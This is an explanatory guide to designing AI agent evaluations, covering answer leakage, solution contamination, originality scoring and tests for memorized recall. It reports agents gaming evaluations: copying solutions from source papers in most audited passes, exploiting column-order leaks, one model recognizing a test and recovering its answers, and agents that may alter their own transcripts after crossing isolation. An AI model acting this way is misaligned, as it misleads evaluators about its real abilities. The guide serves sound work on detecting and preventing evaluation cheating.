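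A program that generates such data usually creates causes before effects, because it calculates each effect from its causes. If it also writes the columns in that order, every causal arrow points from left to right. An agent that assumes this doesn't have to work out any directions. It only has to decide which earlier columns help predict each variable, which is an ordinary statistical problem. Ten variables can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and the agent can read a correct order from the table's columns.

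In the case Shao and colleagues describe, using the column order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. That increase of 0.621 measures how much of the answer the generator leaked. Someone reading the submitted code would probably notice nothing wrong, because assumptions about order are common in causal discovery and the program opens no forbidden file.

A designer can hide the original column order by shuffling the columns separately for each instance and making sure their names don't preserve it. To test this, the designer can write a crude solver that assumes every arrow points from left to right. If the solver still beats randomly chosen directions after the shuffle, something else in the data is revealing the order.

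Shao and colleagues built this case to test whether their audit could handle a shortcut hidden in normal-looking code. It shows how large such a leak can be, but it isn't evidence that agents often exploit one. The benchmark they adapted it from had no positive findings in 139 ordinary traces.

### What the audit found

The audit found the highest rate on Frontier Science, a set of science problems from OpenAI. Scientists who had or were working towards doctorates wrote its research problems, and reviewers checked them for direct overlap with published work (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *FrontierScience*). In the audited runs, however, agents often found the scientific paper behind a problem and copied its solution.

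Shao and colleagues examined the 494 passing runs out of 960 by two models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6. Their detector, a language model that judges selected evidence from each trace, classed 331 of the passes (67.0%) as misleading. The rates were similar for the two models (65.0% and 69.7%). If none of those 331 runs could have passed without shortcuts, the overall pass rate would have been 17% instead of 51%. Some presumably could have, so the pass rate without shortcuts is probably between those two figures.

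These results do not discredit OpenAI's original scores, because OpenAI tested its models without browsing. The same problems can be a valid test in a closed setup but not when the agent can search.

To check the detector, people labelled 53 of the Frontier Science traces by hand. They found 38 cases of copying, of which the detector caught 29, a recall of 0.76. The detector also flagged two runs in which the agent had derived the answer itself, so 29 of its 31 positive findings were correct, a precision of 0.94. Because it missed nine cases and wrongly flagged only two, the 67.0% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

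The audit also reports that removing access to the source paper lowered the score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is exactly the difference between the average score for traces that closely matched the source (0.850) and the average for the others (0.403). The figure may therefore compare runs that found the paper with runs that didn't, in which case some of the gap could come from other differences between the runs. Repeating the same tasks with the paper blocked would be stronger evidence.

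AutoLab's rate of 66.7% measures something different from Frontier Science's nearly identical rate. It is the share of tasks (24 of 36) that had a possible shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the auditors examined only traces they had picked out as suspicious, so the 21.7% they found there can't be taken as the rate for the whole benchmark.

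The audit barely covers recall. Human reviewers judged that the agent had relied on memory without using any tools in three of the 53 labelled traces, and the audit treated these as out of scope. It did count the published sorting network case, though that agent's trace contained no search, so the audit's scope isn't entirely consistent.

### Measuring lookup with paired runs

A designer can estimate how much looking up the answer affects an agent's score by running the same agent twice, first with the suspected route to the answer open and then with it closed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes such a comparison for SWE-bench Pro. The two environments contain the same working files, but one also retains project history from after the bug's date. An agent that doesn't use the later history should score the same in both, apart from random variation.

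*Claw-SWE-Bench* tested eight models on 300 tasks, with and without the later history. No model scored higher with the history removed. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, or 24 tasks, and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0. If removing the history made no difference, the chance that no model would score higher would be about 1 in 256, the same as getting eight tails in a row.

Closing the network also removes documentation and software packages, which makes its effect on scores harder to interpret. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of game programming, four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source code when the network was open, and all four scored higher than in a sealed environment. Direct reuse of that code probably explains much of the difference, but access to documentation and packages could explain some of it. The designer can separate the two effects by installing the packages and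 an offline copy of the documentation in both environments.

Some evaluations test an agent's ability to search, so the agent can't work offline. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such agents find benchmark material online, using six sets of medical questions. It distinguishes pages that merely identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its context, and pages that also give the answer. Only the last kind consistently helped. On one set of exam questions, the main agent's accuracy rose from 8% to 90% on the turn after it retrieved an answer, although the 8% is artificially low because turns in which the agent gave no answer counted as wrong. Overall, contamination raised scores by up to 4%.

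Frequent leakage doesn't necessarily change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, because it could answer nearly all the questions from memory or by reasoning.

The researchers recommend that all agents search the same isolated collection of documents, and that evaluators keep a full record of searches. Designers also need to check whether the tasks were drawn from the sources in that collection. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a different set whose questions came from PubMed articles.

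### NIST's guidance

In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published advice based on a search of its own evaluation records. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the realistic setting. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't consult next month's version of the code.

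Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that solution contamination produced at least 0.3% of the logged results on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The true rates could be higher because the review could have missed cases. Both figures are much lower than *AuraForge*'s 16%, but they count only successful solutions, and the agents were older.

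CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends matching network access to the task. CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. For security evaluations, it lets agents install packages and visit approved sites, because they have legitimate reasons to consult documentation. Installing packages is risky in a repair task, since a newer version of the library may contain the fix. The designer can avoid this by installing suitable versions beforehand.

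CAISI also advises evaluators to remove leaked solutions from the environment and to state the rules clearly. One of its old rules prohibited looking up further information about a security flaw, which would have ruled out the normal practice of inspecting the program's source code. The new version allows agents to read the source code but not published analyses or attacks.

A written rule tells a reviewer what counts as a violation, but it doesn't prevent one. Angulo and colleagues therefore don't count instructions as a control, and the *AuraForge* results support that position. CAISI enforces its rules by reviewing transcripts and failing runs that break them. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several language models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rate their confidence in any violation from 1 to 10. The published results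 include only violations with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked the successful cases.

Documenting whether agents have internet access also matters. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. The benchmark's instructions had not specified which setting to use, and the two sets of scores were not strictly comparable.

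At least one model has recognized a test and recovered its answers, so a designer can't count on the agent treating an evaluation like any other job. Isolation can fail as well, as it did during a security evaluation in July 2026. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary separately, because an agent that has crossed it may also have altered its own transcript. They want evaluators to publish their controls with each score and to write "unknown" where they can't establish something. For the delivery task, such a record might read:

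The agent could reach only the model provider's servers. Its environment contained the addresses, a distance table and offline documentation. We kept the seed, reference routes and grader on another machine, and showed the agent no scores before its final submission. Two people reviewed every transcript and found no instance of the agent looking up a solution. We did not monitor the network boundary independently, so we do not know whether the agent crossed it.

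## Scoring originality without rewarding mere difference

Suppose two agents submit valid delivery routes that cost 108. One used the method most people would try first, and the other used one few would think of. The hidden check gives both 0.58. To record the difference, a designer needs a measure of originality, meaning how far a valid solution departs from those already known or commonly given.

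Psychologists have tried to measure originality since the 1950s, mostly with exercises such as listing uses for a brick. Every scoring method they have tried can reward an answer for being different even when it isn't good, and agent evaluations have the same problem.

### Counting how many solvers had the same idea

J. P. Guilford and Ellis Paul Torrance, who developed many of the early tests, treated uncommon answers as original. The simplest formula subtracts an answer's share of the pool from 1:

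rarity = 1 − (solvers who used the approach / all solvers in the pool)

In the delivery task, an agent might sort the addresses by compass direction from the depot and give each van one wedge of the map. If 2 of 100 programmers who have never planned deliveries do this, the approach scores 1 − 2/100 = 0.98. Among 100 logistics specialists, 40 might do it because the method is in their textbooks, so the same routes would score 0.60. A rarity score therefore means little unless the designer states who was in the pool.

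Some tests give a point only for an answer that nobody else gave, so the result depends on the size of the pool. If 2% of programmers would use the wedge method, an agent that uses it has a 68% chance of being the only one in a pool with 19 other solvers (0.98¹⁹), but only a 2% chance in a pool with 199. Other tests give a point for any answer that fewer than 5% of people gave. This depends less on the size of the pool, but in a small pool an answer's share can fall on the wrong side of 5% by chance.

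Pools are usually too small to show how rare an unusual answer is. In *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020) analysed 202 people's uses for a paperclip, a garbage bag and a rope, and calculated the reliability of each answer's estimated frequency, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. Overall reliability was .62 to .67, but only about .50 for answers that a single person gave. They consider the usual samples of 100 to 200 people inadequate, especially for the most original answers. In the delivery example, 2 users out of 100 are compatible with a true share between about 0.2% and 7%, so we can't tell whether the wedge method meets the 5% threshold.

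Someone also has to decide which answers are the same. Forthmann and colleagues counted answers as equal if they differed only in irrelevant ways, such as "drinking milk" and "drinking juice" as uses for a cup. This is harder with programs, because all 100 solutions are unique if every difference in code counts, but hardly any are if only the broadest strategy counts. Two people should therefore sort the solutions into approaches independently, without knowing which came from the agent, and the designer should publish the categories.

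### More attempts, more chances to be original

People who give more answers tend to score as more original, because each answer is another chance to earn a point. *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) reports a correlation of .89 between the number of answers and the number of unique ones in a classic dataset from 1965, and a median of .88 in the large sample behind Torrance's test. With correlations this high, the originality score measures little beyond the number of answers.

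An agent usually submits one solution per run, but evaluators often allow several runs and keep the best. If each run has a 4% chance of producing an unusual approach, an agent has an 18% chance of producing at least one in five runs and an 87% chance in fifty. A designer who compares agents on originality should give them the same number of runs.

*The Dynamics of Creative Ideation* lists the usual remedies, including averaging originality over all of a person's answers and having judges rate the answers. Silvia and others published top-two scoring in 2008. In this method, people circle their two best answers and only the ratings of those two count, so someone with thirty ideas has no automatic advantage over someone with five.

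Scoring only the top two answers makes the score less reliable. Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty report in *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!* that reliability in one earlier study ranged from .59 to .79 for top-two scoring and from .64 to .90 for the average of all answers. They recommend keeping the weaker answers and using them in a statistical model to estimate the quality of the best ones more precisely. A designer could ask an agent for three different delivery plans, have it nominate one before it sees any scores, and keep the other two for the analysis.

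### Expert judges

People can distinguish a clever answer from a silly one, which rarity counts can't do. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, experts in a field independently rate poems, collages or stories. They aren't trained in how to rate and use their own idea of what is creative. Researchers treat agreement among the experts as evidence that the ratings are valid. Many regard the technique as a gold standard, though Cseh and Jeffries point out in *A scattered CAT* that its reliability is affected by procedural choices.

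There are no obvious experts on uses for a brick, so researchers usually give student assistants some guidelines and ask them to rate each answer from 1 to 5. This is a lot of work. In a study by Silvia and colleagues, 226 students produced more than 3,200 uses for a brick and a knife, which required 9,672 ratings from three judges. A quicker method, giving each student's whole list a single rating, took only 1,356 ratings. But the quick scores were less closely related to personality traits that usually accompany creativity, such as openness to experience. Personality accounted for 15.5% of the variation in the quick scores, compared with 48.3% for top-two scoring.

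Experts can judge agent work. Three logistics planners, for example, could rate the valid delivery plans after the designer removes comments, formats the code uniformly and hides which plans came from agents. Unlike a pool of programmers, they would recognize the wedge method from their textbooks. They should rate originality separately from quality, or an elegant standard plan may get credit for being new.

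A written rubric might save some of their time. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* compared three ways of scoring the same people's ideas. Scores based on fixed criteria correlated .89 with experts' scores, and scores based on rarity in the sample correlated .81. The agreement is encouraging, but the number of ideas per person varied widely (mean 23, standard deviation 15), and any scores summed over ideas would agree partly for that reason.

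Even a reliable score applies only to the kind of task that produced it. Baer (2008), replying to Silvia and others' paper on top-two scoring, argues that creativity is not a general ability, because his own studies found little correlation between ratings of people's work in different domains. An agent that writes original delivery plans may write ordinary database code, so the designer should report originality separately for each type of task.

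### Distance in meaning

A computer can do the rating almost for free. Language software can represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the company the word keeps in a large body of text. "Hammer" and "nail" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors point in similar directions, while "hammer" and "tissue" are further apart. The semantic distance between two words is

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their vectors

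In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, Beaty and Johnson (2020) score a use for a box as more original the further its wording is from "box" in meaning. They combined five sets of word vectors to measure this distance and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was .91 in a study of 171 people who listed uses for a box and a rope, .75 in a second study with the same objects, and .45 in a third that used only a brick.

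These correlations compare people's overall scores, so they are weak evidence about any single answer. As *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* explains, a high correlation doesn't make distance interchangeable with human judgement, and the existing evidence doesn't support using distance to assess individuals.

The method's scores also depend on an answer's length and wording. When Beaty and Johnson added the word vectors of each answer together, longer answers scored as less original, and the correlation with human ratings was −.37. When they multiplied the vectors instead, longer answers scored as more original. The judges also preferred longer answers, which probably explains part of the .91.

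Vocabulary can distort distance scores, particularly in comparisons between people and AI systems. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, three AI systems used the abbreviation "DIY" 14 times, while 256 people used it twice. The researchers had to edit the answers before scoring so that this difference wouldn't affect the distances. In code, renaming Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` would change the distance without changing what the program does.

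Scoring by distance can also reward nonsense. In another of Beaty and Johnson's studies, people produced a creative verb for each of a series of nouns. Distance correlated .73 with judges' ratings of novelty and −.81 with ratings of appropriateness. A hidden check can remove programs that don't work, but the score would still measure differences in words rather than methods.

### Forbidding the familiar technique

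Instead of waiting for an unusual solution, a designer can forbid the usual one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, called this denial prompting and used it to build a dataset named NeoCoder. They started with 199 recent problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and repeated three steps up to five times for each:

1. GPT-4 solved the problem under the current restrictions.
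2. GPT-4 listed the techniques in its solution, such as loops or recursion (a function that calls itself).
3. A program picked one of these at random and added it to the list of forbidden techniques.

In one problem, the list grew from "for loop" to include "if statement" and then "while loop". Models then attempted every version, and Lu and colleagues compared the techniques in each solution with those in 30 correct human solutions to the same problem:

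score = (1 if the program is correct and obeys the bans, otherwise 0) × (techniques absent from the human solutions / all techniques used)

A correct program with three techniques, one of which no human solution used, scores 1/3. GPT-4 had the best results overall:

| Forbidden techniques | Correct and obeys the bans | Share of techniques new to the human solutions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
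| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-4's programs used more new techniques as the bans accumulated, but from the fourth ban on, none of the programs was an acceptable solution. Judged by the third column alone, the model would seem to have become more than three times as original. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the table is useful as a warning about how to measure originality rather than as evidence about current agents.

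Denial prompting is a weak defence against recall if it bans only programming constructs. A model that has memorized a solution with a `for` loop can rewrite it with a `while` loop and keep the idea. To block recall, the designer would have to ban the decisive method, such as dividing the map into wedges. That may also make the task harder for agents that haven't memorized a solution, so it needs the same kind of control as an altered repository. Enforcement would also miss some violations, since GPT-4 detected 94% of the techniques that a human programmer identified in a pilot.

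Lu and colleagues warned that later models might train on NeoCoder's problems, and suggested adding newer ones. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a broader test of creativity in language models, adopted NeoCoder's scoring method and its original problems more than a year after the problems had appeared. If a model uses few new techniques on that test, it could therefore either lack ideas or remember the human solutions.

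Banning a whole strategy is more informative. When Sharma and colleagues stopped the strongest agents from writing programs that generate Brainfuck, the agents solved far fewer problems, which showed how much they had depended on that strategy.

### Performance gain and novelty as separate scores

NeoCoder's formula multiplies correctness by novelty, so a correct program that uses only familiar techniques gets the same zero as a broken one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, keep the two measures apart. For a solution *s*, they define

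*G*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − *V*(best known solution)

*N*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) × min *D*(*s*, *h*), over all known solutions *h*

*V* is the performance score, and the gain *G* is positive only if the agent scores higher than every known solution. *C* is 1 if the submission is valid and 0 if it isn't. *D* is the distance between two methods, and novelty *N* is the distance from the submission's method to the nearest known method.

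To calculate *D*, an AI agent first reduces each program to a plain-language summary and an outline of its steps. GPT-5 then compares the two descriptions in six respects, such as how they frame the problem, and rates their difference in each from 0 (the same) to 4 (completely different). *D* is the average rating, rescaled to 0–100. For instance, ratings of 2, 1, 0, 3, 2 and 1 average 1.5, which gives a distance of 37.5. If the other known solutions are further away, the novelty score is 37.5.

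Zhang and colleagues began with 197 problems from competitions and classic mathematics, and kept 18 that had working evaluators and room for improvement. They ran three agents on ten of these tasks, including classifying stages of sleep, recommending products and packing circles into a square. Each agent used the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and had three runs of up to 12 hours per task. Only the best valid run counted.

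| Agent | Tasks with a valid submission | Average gain, relative to the best known score | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 7 of 10 | −0.45 | 56.6 |
| CodeAct | 6 of 10 | −0.69 | 54.9 |
| AIDE | 5 of 10 | −0.64 | 46.7 |

No agent beat the best human solution on any task. The averages cover different sets of tasks, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that counted every failure as the worst possible result. MLAB still had a significantly larger gain than the other two, but the differences in novelty were not significant. Current agents are much stronger, so these results are better evidence about the two measures than about what agents can do today.

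The highest novelty score in the experiment, 83.3, went to a CodeAct submission that classified images of cells. It scored 0.09 on that task, while the best known solution scored 99.76. The submission counted as valid because it ran and was in the right format. Zhang and colleagues would call it unsuccessful exploration, since they count a novel method as an innovation only if it roughly matches or beats the best known solution. A single combined score might have made it look like a partial success.

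AIDE's performance fell on all three tasks where it was asked to be innovative. Novelty rose from 35 to 58 on circle packing and slightly on sleep classification, but fell from 71 to 50 on the third task. These results weakly support the paper's statement that the prompt improved novelty, and suggest that asking for originality is an unreliable way to get it.

The distance measure has had only a small test. On 50 sets of short programs, it correctly placed copies with superficial changes, such as renamed variables, closer to the original on average (1.0) than programs that used a different algorithm or implementation (9.75). But when three graduate students rated eight of the sets, GPT-5's ranking of which program was further from the original matched theirs in only six. In one of the other two, it rated a superficially changed copy as further from the original than the program the students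 considered different.

The same score also means different things on different tasks. Using a different algorithm in a short program scored 9.75 on average, while pairs of published machine-learning methods from the same school of thought averaged 48. A designer can calibrate the scale for each task by measuring how far each known solution is from its nearest known neighbour. If those distances are around 50, an agent's score of 50 is ordinary for that task.

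### A two-step rule

The cell-image submission and the GPT-4 results point to the same procedure:

1. The hidden check decides whether the submission is valid. An invalid submission gets no originality score.
2. The designer reports the originality of each valid submission beside its performance score, and never adds or multiplies the two.

For the delivery task, with a pool of 100 programmers and invented figures, the report might read:

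| Submission | Cost | Performance | Programmers using the approach | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 120 | 0 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Standard method, well tuned | 108 | 0.58 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Wedge method | 108 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Addresses in random order | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Routes that skip an address | 96 | Invalid | – | Not scored |

Averaging the two scores would give the random order 0.50 and the well-tuned standard method 0.44, so the random order would rank higher despite being useless. Multiplying them would give the wedge method 0.57 and the well-tuned standard method 0.17, although a customer would pay the same for both. Reporting the scores in separate columns makes it obvious that the random order scores well only on difference. When summarizing an agent's originality, the designer should leave out valid submissions that perform worse than the standard method.

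### When the best answer is the standard one

A good solution need not be original, though reporting originality as a separate figure can still suggest that it should be. On the `kernS` task, a maintainer wants the obvious short repair, and an agent that finds an unusual one has probably made the code worse. Good solutions to optimization problems also tend to resemble one another. When Zhang and colleagues let AIDE improve an existing circle packing step by step, novelty first rose and then declined as the packing got better.

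A designer can first check whether originality is worth measuring by looking at how independent solvers approach the task. If 95 of 100 correct solutions use the same approach, the task leaves little room for originality, and an originality score of 0.05 is not evidence about the agent.

### When the difference is superficial

A remembered solution can also look new. The three-item sorting network described earlier compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2. Turning it upside down gives another valid network, which compares 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. No step matches the corresponding step of the original, so the two would look completely different in a step-by-step comparison. An agent could do the same to the published 60-comparator network without discovering anything.

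The designer should therefore test the distance measure on disguised copies of the reference solution before using it. To make the copies, the designer renames variables, reorders independent steps, translates the solution into another language and, where the problem allows, reflects it. All the copies should score close to zero. If one doesn't, the designer needs to make the measure ignore that kind of change, for example by first converting every network to a standard orientation.

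### What originality says about recall

An unusual answer may come from memory. In *Old or New?*, Silvia, Nusbaum and Beaty (2015) asked 143 students for creative uses for a box and a rope, then had them mark each idea as old (seen or heard of before) or new (just thought of). The students gave an average of 4.75 old ideas and 3.62 new ones per object, so more than half of their answers were remembered. Judges rated the new ideas as more creative, and the old ones tended to come first.

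An idea's originality gives some evidence of whether it came from memory, at least in people, but not enough to classify a single answer. Students who got high ratings for their new ideas usually got high ratings for their old ones too (the correlation was .75). The method also relies on people knowing where their ideas came from. A designer would need to check an agent's label for its own solution against other evidence.

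The wedge method scores 0.98 among the programmers, but an agent whose model was trained on logistics textbooks may have memorized it. Novelty scores have the same weakness because they depend on which solutions the designer has collected. InnoGym has one to seven known solutions per task, so an agent that reproduces a published method missing from the collection would appear to have invented it.

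Rarity is more useful when the agent's approach matches a published solution. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent remembers the published delivery plan, and a 95% chance that it would use the plan's approach if it did. If 40% of solvers who have never seen the plan use the same approach, a match multiplies the odds of recall by 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4, which raises the probability from 10% to 21%. If only 2% of them use it, the factor is 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, and the probability rises to 84%.

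This calculation requires a pool of solvers who haven't seen the published solution and are about as capable as the agent. Stronger solvers may find a good approach much more often than the general pool does, which would make a match weaker evidence of memorization. The strongest evidence is therefore a match on arbitrary details that skill doesn't favour, such as the name `edit_only` or an unnecessary step in the published solution.

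If the agent's approach doesn't match a known solution, that is some evidence that the agent didn't use that solution. But the agent could have remembered a different one, or remembered only the decisive part and built something unusual around it. An originality score also can't show how many tasks the agent passed only because of recall, since an agent can remember a standard solution that it would have found anyway.

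## Measuring how much recall remains in the results

Isolation doesn't remove what the model has memorized, so for a task taken from Django or any other public project, the evaluator still has to estimate how much of the score depends on memorization.

Researchers use five main methods. The table lists them from the most direct evidence that a model remembers a solution to the least direct.

| Method | Procedure | What a positive result suggests | Other explanations |
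|---|---|---|---|
| Ask without context | Request the solution, or part of it, while withholding what a solver would need | The model knows something it could only have learned in training | A good guess, or a clue in the question |
| Continue a solution | Show the beginning and compare the model's continuation with the original | The model retains that text | The rest was predictable |
| Compare code | Measure the overlap between the submitted and the original code | The agent wrote from memory | The task has few natural solutions |
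| Search transcripts | Look for details that nobody gave the agent | The agent recalled something during the run | The reviewer mistook ordinary knowledge for recall |
| Compare scores | Test the agent on older and newer tasks, or on similar benchmarks | Memory raises the score | The two sets differ in difficulty |

As OpenAI's questioning of three models showed, direct evidence of memory can reveal very little about how many points memory adds.

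### Asking for the solution without its context

In the best-known test, Liang and colleagues asked models to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. o3 was right for 76% of SWE-bench Verified issues, partly because 27% of them include the file's path. On the rest, o3 still got 70% right, compared with 50% on newer issues from the same projects and 47% on issues from other popular projects.

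A model may be able to name the file just from knowing the codebase, so Liang and colleagues also ran a harder test. They deleted every function that the reference solution changes, gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the missing functions' names, and asked it to rewrite them. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occur in the original. (A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket.) Claude Opus 4 scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other projects. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced much less of the original text, scoring 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

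Liang and colleagues also checked whether each answer was closer to the repaired function or to the buggy one. This helps separate memory of the fix from memory of the codebase, because a model that knows the codebase in general could reproduce either version. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired version. On the newer issues, six of the eight models gave answers closer to the buggy version. The differences were only a few percentage points, but they are what one would expect if the models had seen the older fixes and not the newer ones.

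A model may give an answer even when it remembers nothing, so the evaluator should include some questions about cases that don't exist. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) describes such a control for a life-science benchmark in which models normally predict a clinical outcome from a dossier of evidence. The researchers removed the dossier, asked for the recorded outcome instead of a prediction, and accepted "unknown" as an answer. The model reported recognizing 73.4% of the 286 benchmark cases, but only 6.3% of the 32 nonexistent ones.

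The model was right 83.6% of the time when it gave outcomes from memory and 84.9% of the time when it predicted the same outcomes without the dossier. Memory could therefore account for nearly all of its success without that evidence. A model that knows enough biology might also infer an outcome and report it as a memory, but it would have more trouble inferring how many development programmes the source database lists for each case. The counts the model recalled had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones.

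### Continuing a partly shown solution

Language models learn by predicting how text continues, so a natural memory test is to give them the start of a solution. Liang and colleagues showed each model the lines before each change in the reference solution. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed block exactly. Claude Opus 4 did so on 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12.1%.

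This test has no reported comparison with unseen code, so its figures are hard to interpret. A changed block may be a single obvious line, and a fix with several blocks gives the model several chances.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used a better control. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles the requests in order, starting each one from the code it left after the previous one. Nearly all the original changes predate the models' training cutoffs.

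To test for memory, Cuadron and Gupta gave each model the first 40% of a changed block from a reference solution. They counted the model's continuation as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the test with other changes from the same projects that were also old enough to be in the training data but weren't in the benchmark. The 95% interval in the last column is, roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data.

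| Model | Benchmark changes | Other old changes | Difference in points, paired by project (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 13.8% | +4.0 (−1.7 to +10.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 14.5% | +0.6 (−8.5 to +9.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +2.6 (−3.9 to +9.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 3.2% | +1.6 (−0.8 to +4.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 (−2.1 to +1.7) |
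| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 0.9% | −0.4 (−1.7 to +0.8) |

The first three models clearly remember code from these projects. They show no clear sign of remembering the benchmark's solutions better than other old changes, so the memory probably comes from ordinary training on public repositories. But a claim that the results don't depend on remembered fixes must also cover fixes learned that way.

A low recall rate doesn't prove that a model has memorized little, because the model may refuse to answer. Claude Opus 5 refused to reproduce source code in about a third of the tests, and its 14.1% recall rate covers only the rest.

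An agent that can recite a solution also won't necessarily use it. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 27 blocks exactly in this test, but when it handled the same requests as an agent, its solutions contained on average 20% of those blocks' lines. One reason may be that the agent was building on its own earlier code, where the original lines no longer fitted.

### Comparing the submitted code with the original

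An overlap test examines what the agent actually wrote. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, applied one to 186 tasks in which an agent gets a written specification and an empty folder, and has to build a complete program offline. Each task is based on a public project. They divided the code into overlapping windows of 12 tokens and calculated

containment = windows of the agent's code that also occur in the original / all windows of the agent's code

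Because the agent's code is in the denominator, a short program made entirely of remembered fragments can score 100% even if it leaves out most of the original.

| Model | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Highest containment | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 98.4% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 97.8% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 98.5% | 51.9% |
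| Kimi K3 | 4 | 2 | 94.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 | 91.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 14.4% | 61.2% |

Seven other models also had no task above 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful control because it passed almost as many tasks as the best Claude models, but its code never closely resembled an original. An agent can therefore solve many of these tasks without closely reproducing the original, so memory is by far the most likely explanation for a containment of 98%.

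Overlap with the official fix is much weaker evidence of recall when the solution is short. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 60 old bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Of the agents' 204 passing repairs, 44 shared no line with the official fix. Yan and colleagues read the transcripts for the 53 repairs closest to the official fix, and 47 of those repairs were for six bugs that have few natural fixes.

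The choice of formula can also lead readers to underestimate overlap. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports the number of added lines that occur in both the agent's solution and the original, divided by the number that occur in either. On tasks that involve reorganizing code or writing tests, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. The researchers concluded that the agents shared a third to a half of their added lines with the original. But if both solutions are equally long, a value of *J* means that they share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their lines, which is about 68% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4.

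Even a figure of 68% may not indicate recall, because reorganizing code often means moving existing lines, which then count as added. To interpret such a figure, the evaluator needs to know how much two independent solutions to the same task overlap. Comparing text also misses code that a model recalls in substance but writes differently, as the experiments with Olmo 3 showed.

### Searching transcripts for recalled details

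*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 hours to rebuild three AI tools used in biology. The agents had training data, no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. Four models made 72 attempts in all.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the transcripts and looked for implementation details that the supplied material didn't contain. It was told to ignore standard choices and mentions of the tool's name. It found clear evidence of recall (several accurate and non-obvious details) in 7 attempts and suggestive evidence in 17. It found one or the other in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, a protein-design tool from 2022 with public code, and in 4 of 24 attempts at RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool from 2025.

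The remaining tool has never had public code, so its 24 attempts are a rough check for false alarms. Sonnet flagged three of them, all by Qwen3.8-2.4T with access to the full paper. Sonnet probably mistook details from the paper for memories, although Qwen might have learned something from online discussions of the tool. Across all three tools, Sonnet also flagged more attempts with the full paper (14 of 36) than with the abstract alone (10 of 36). The abstract-only attempts are therefore better evidence, and Sonnet still found signs of recall in 7 of the 12 that concerned ProteinMPNN.

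An unflagged transcript is weaker evidence, because an agent can use a remembered detail without saying where it came from. The study's second check, for exact matches of at least 25 tokens, found little copying. The highest average was 6.3% of the agent's code, for Claude Opus 5 on ProteinMPNN when it was given only the abstract.

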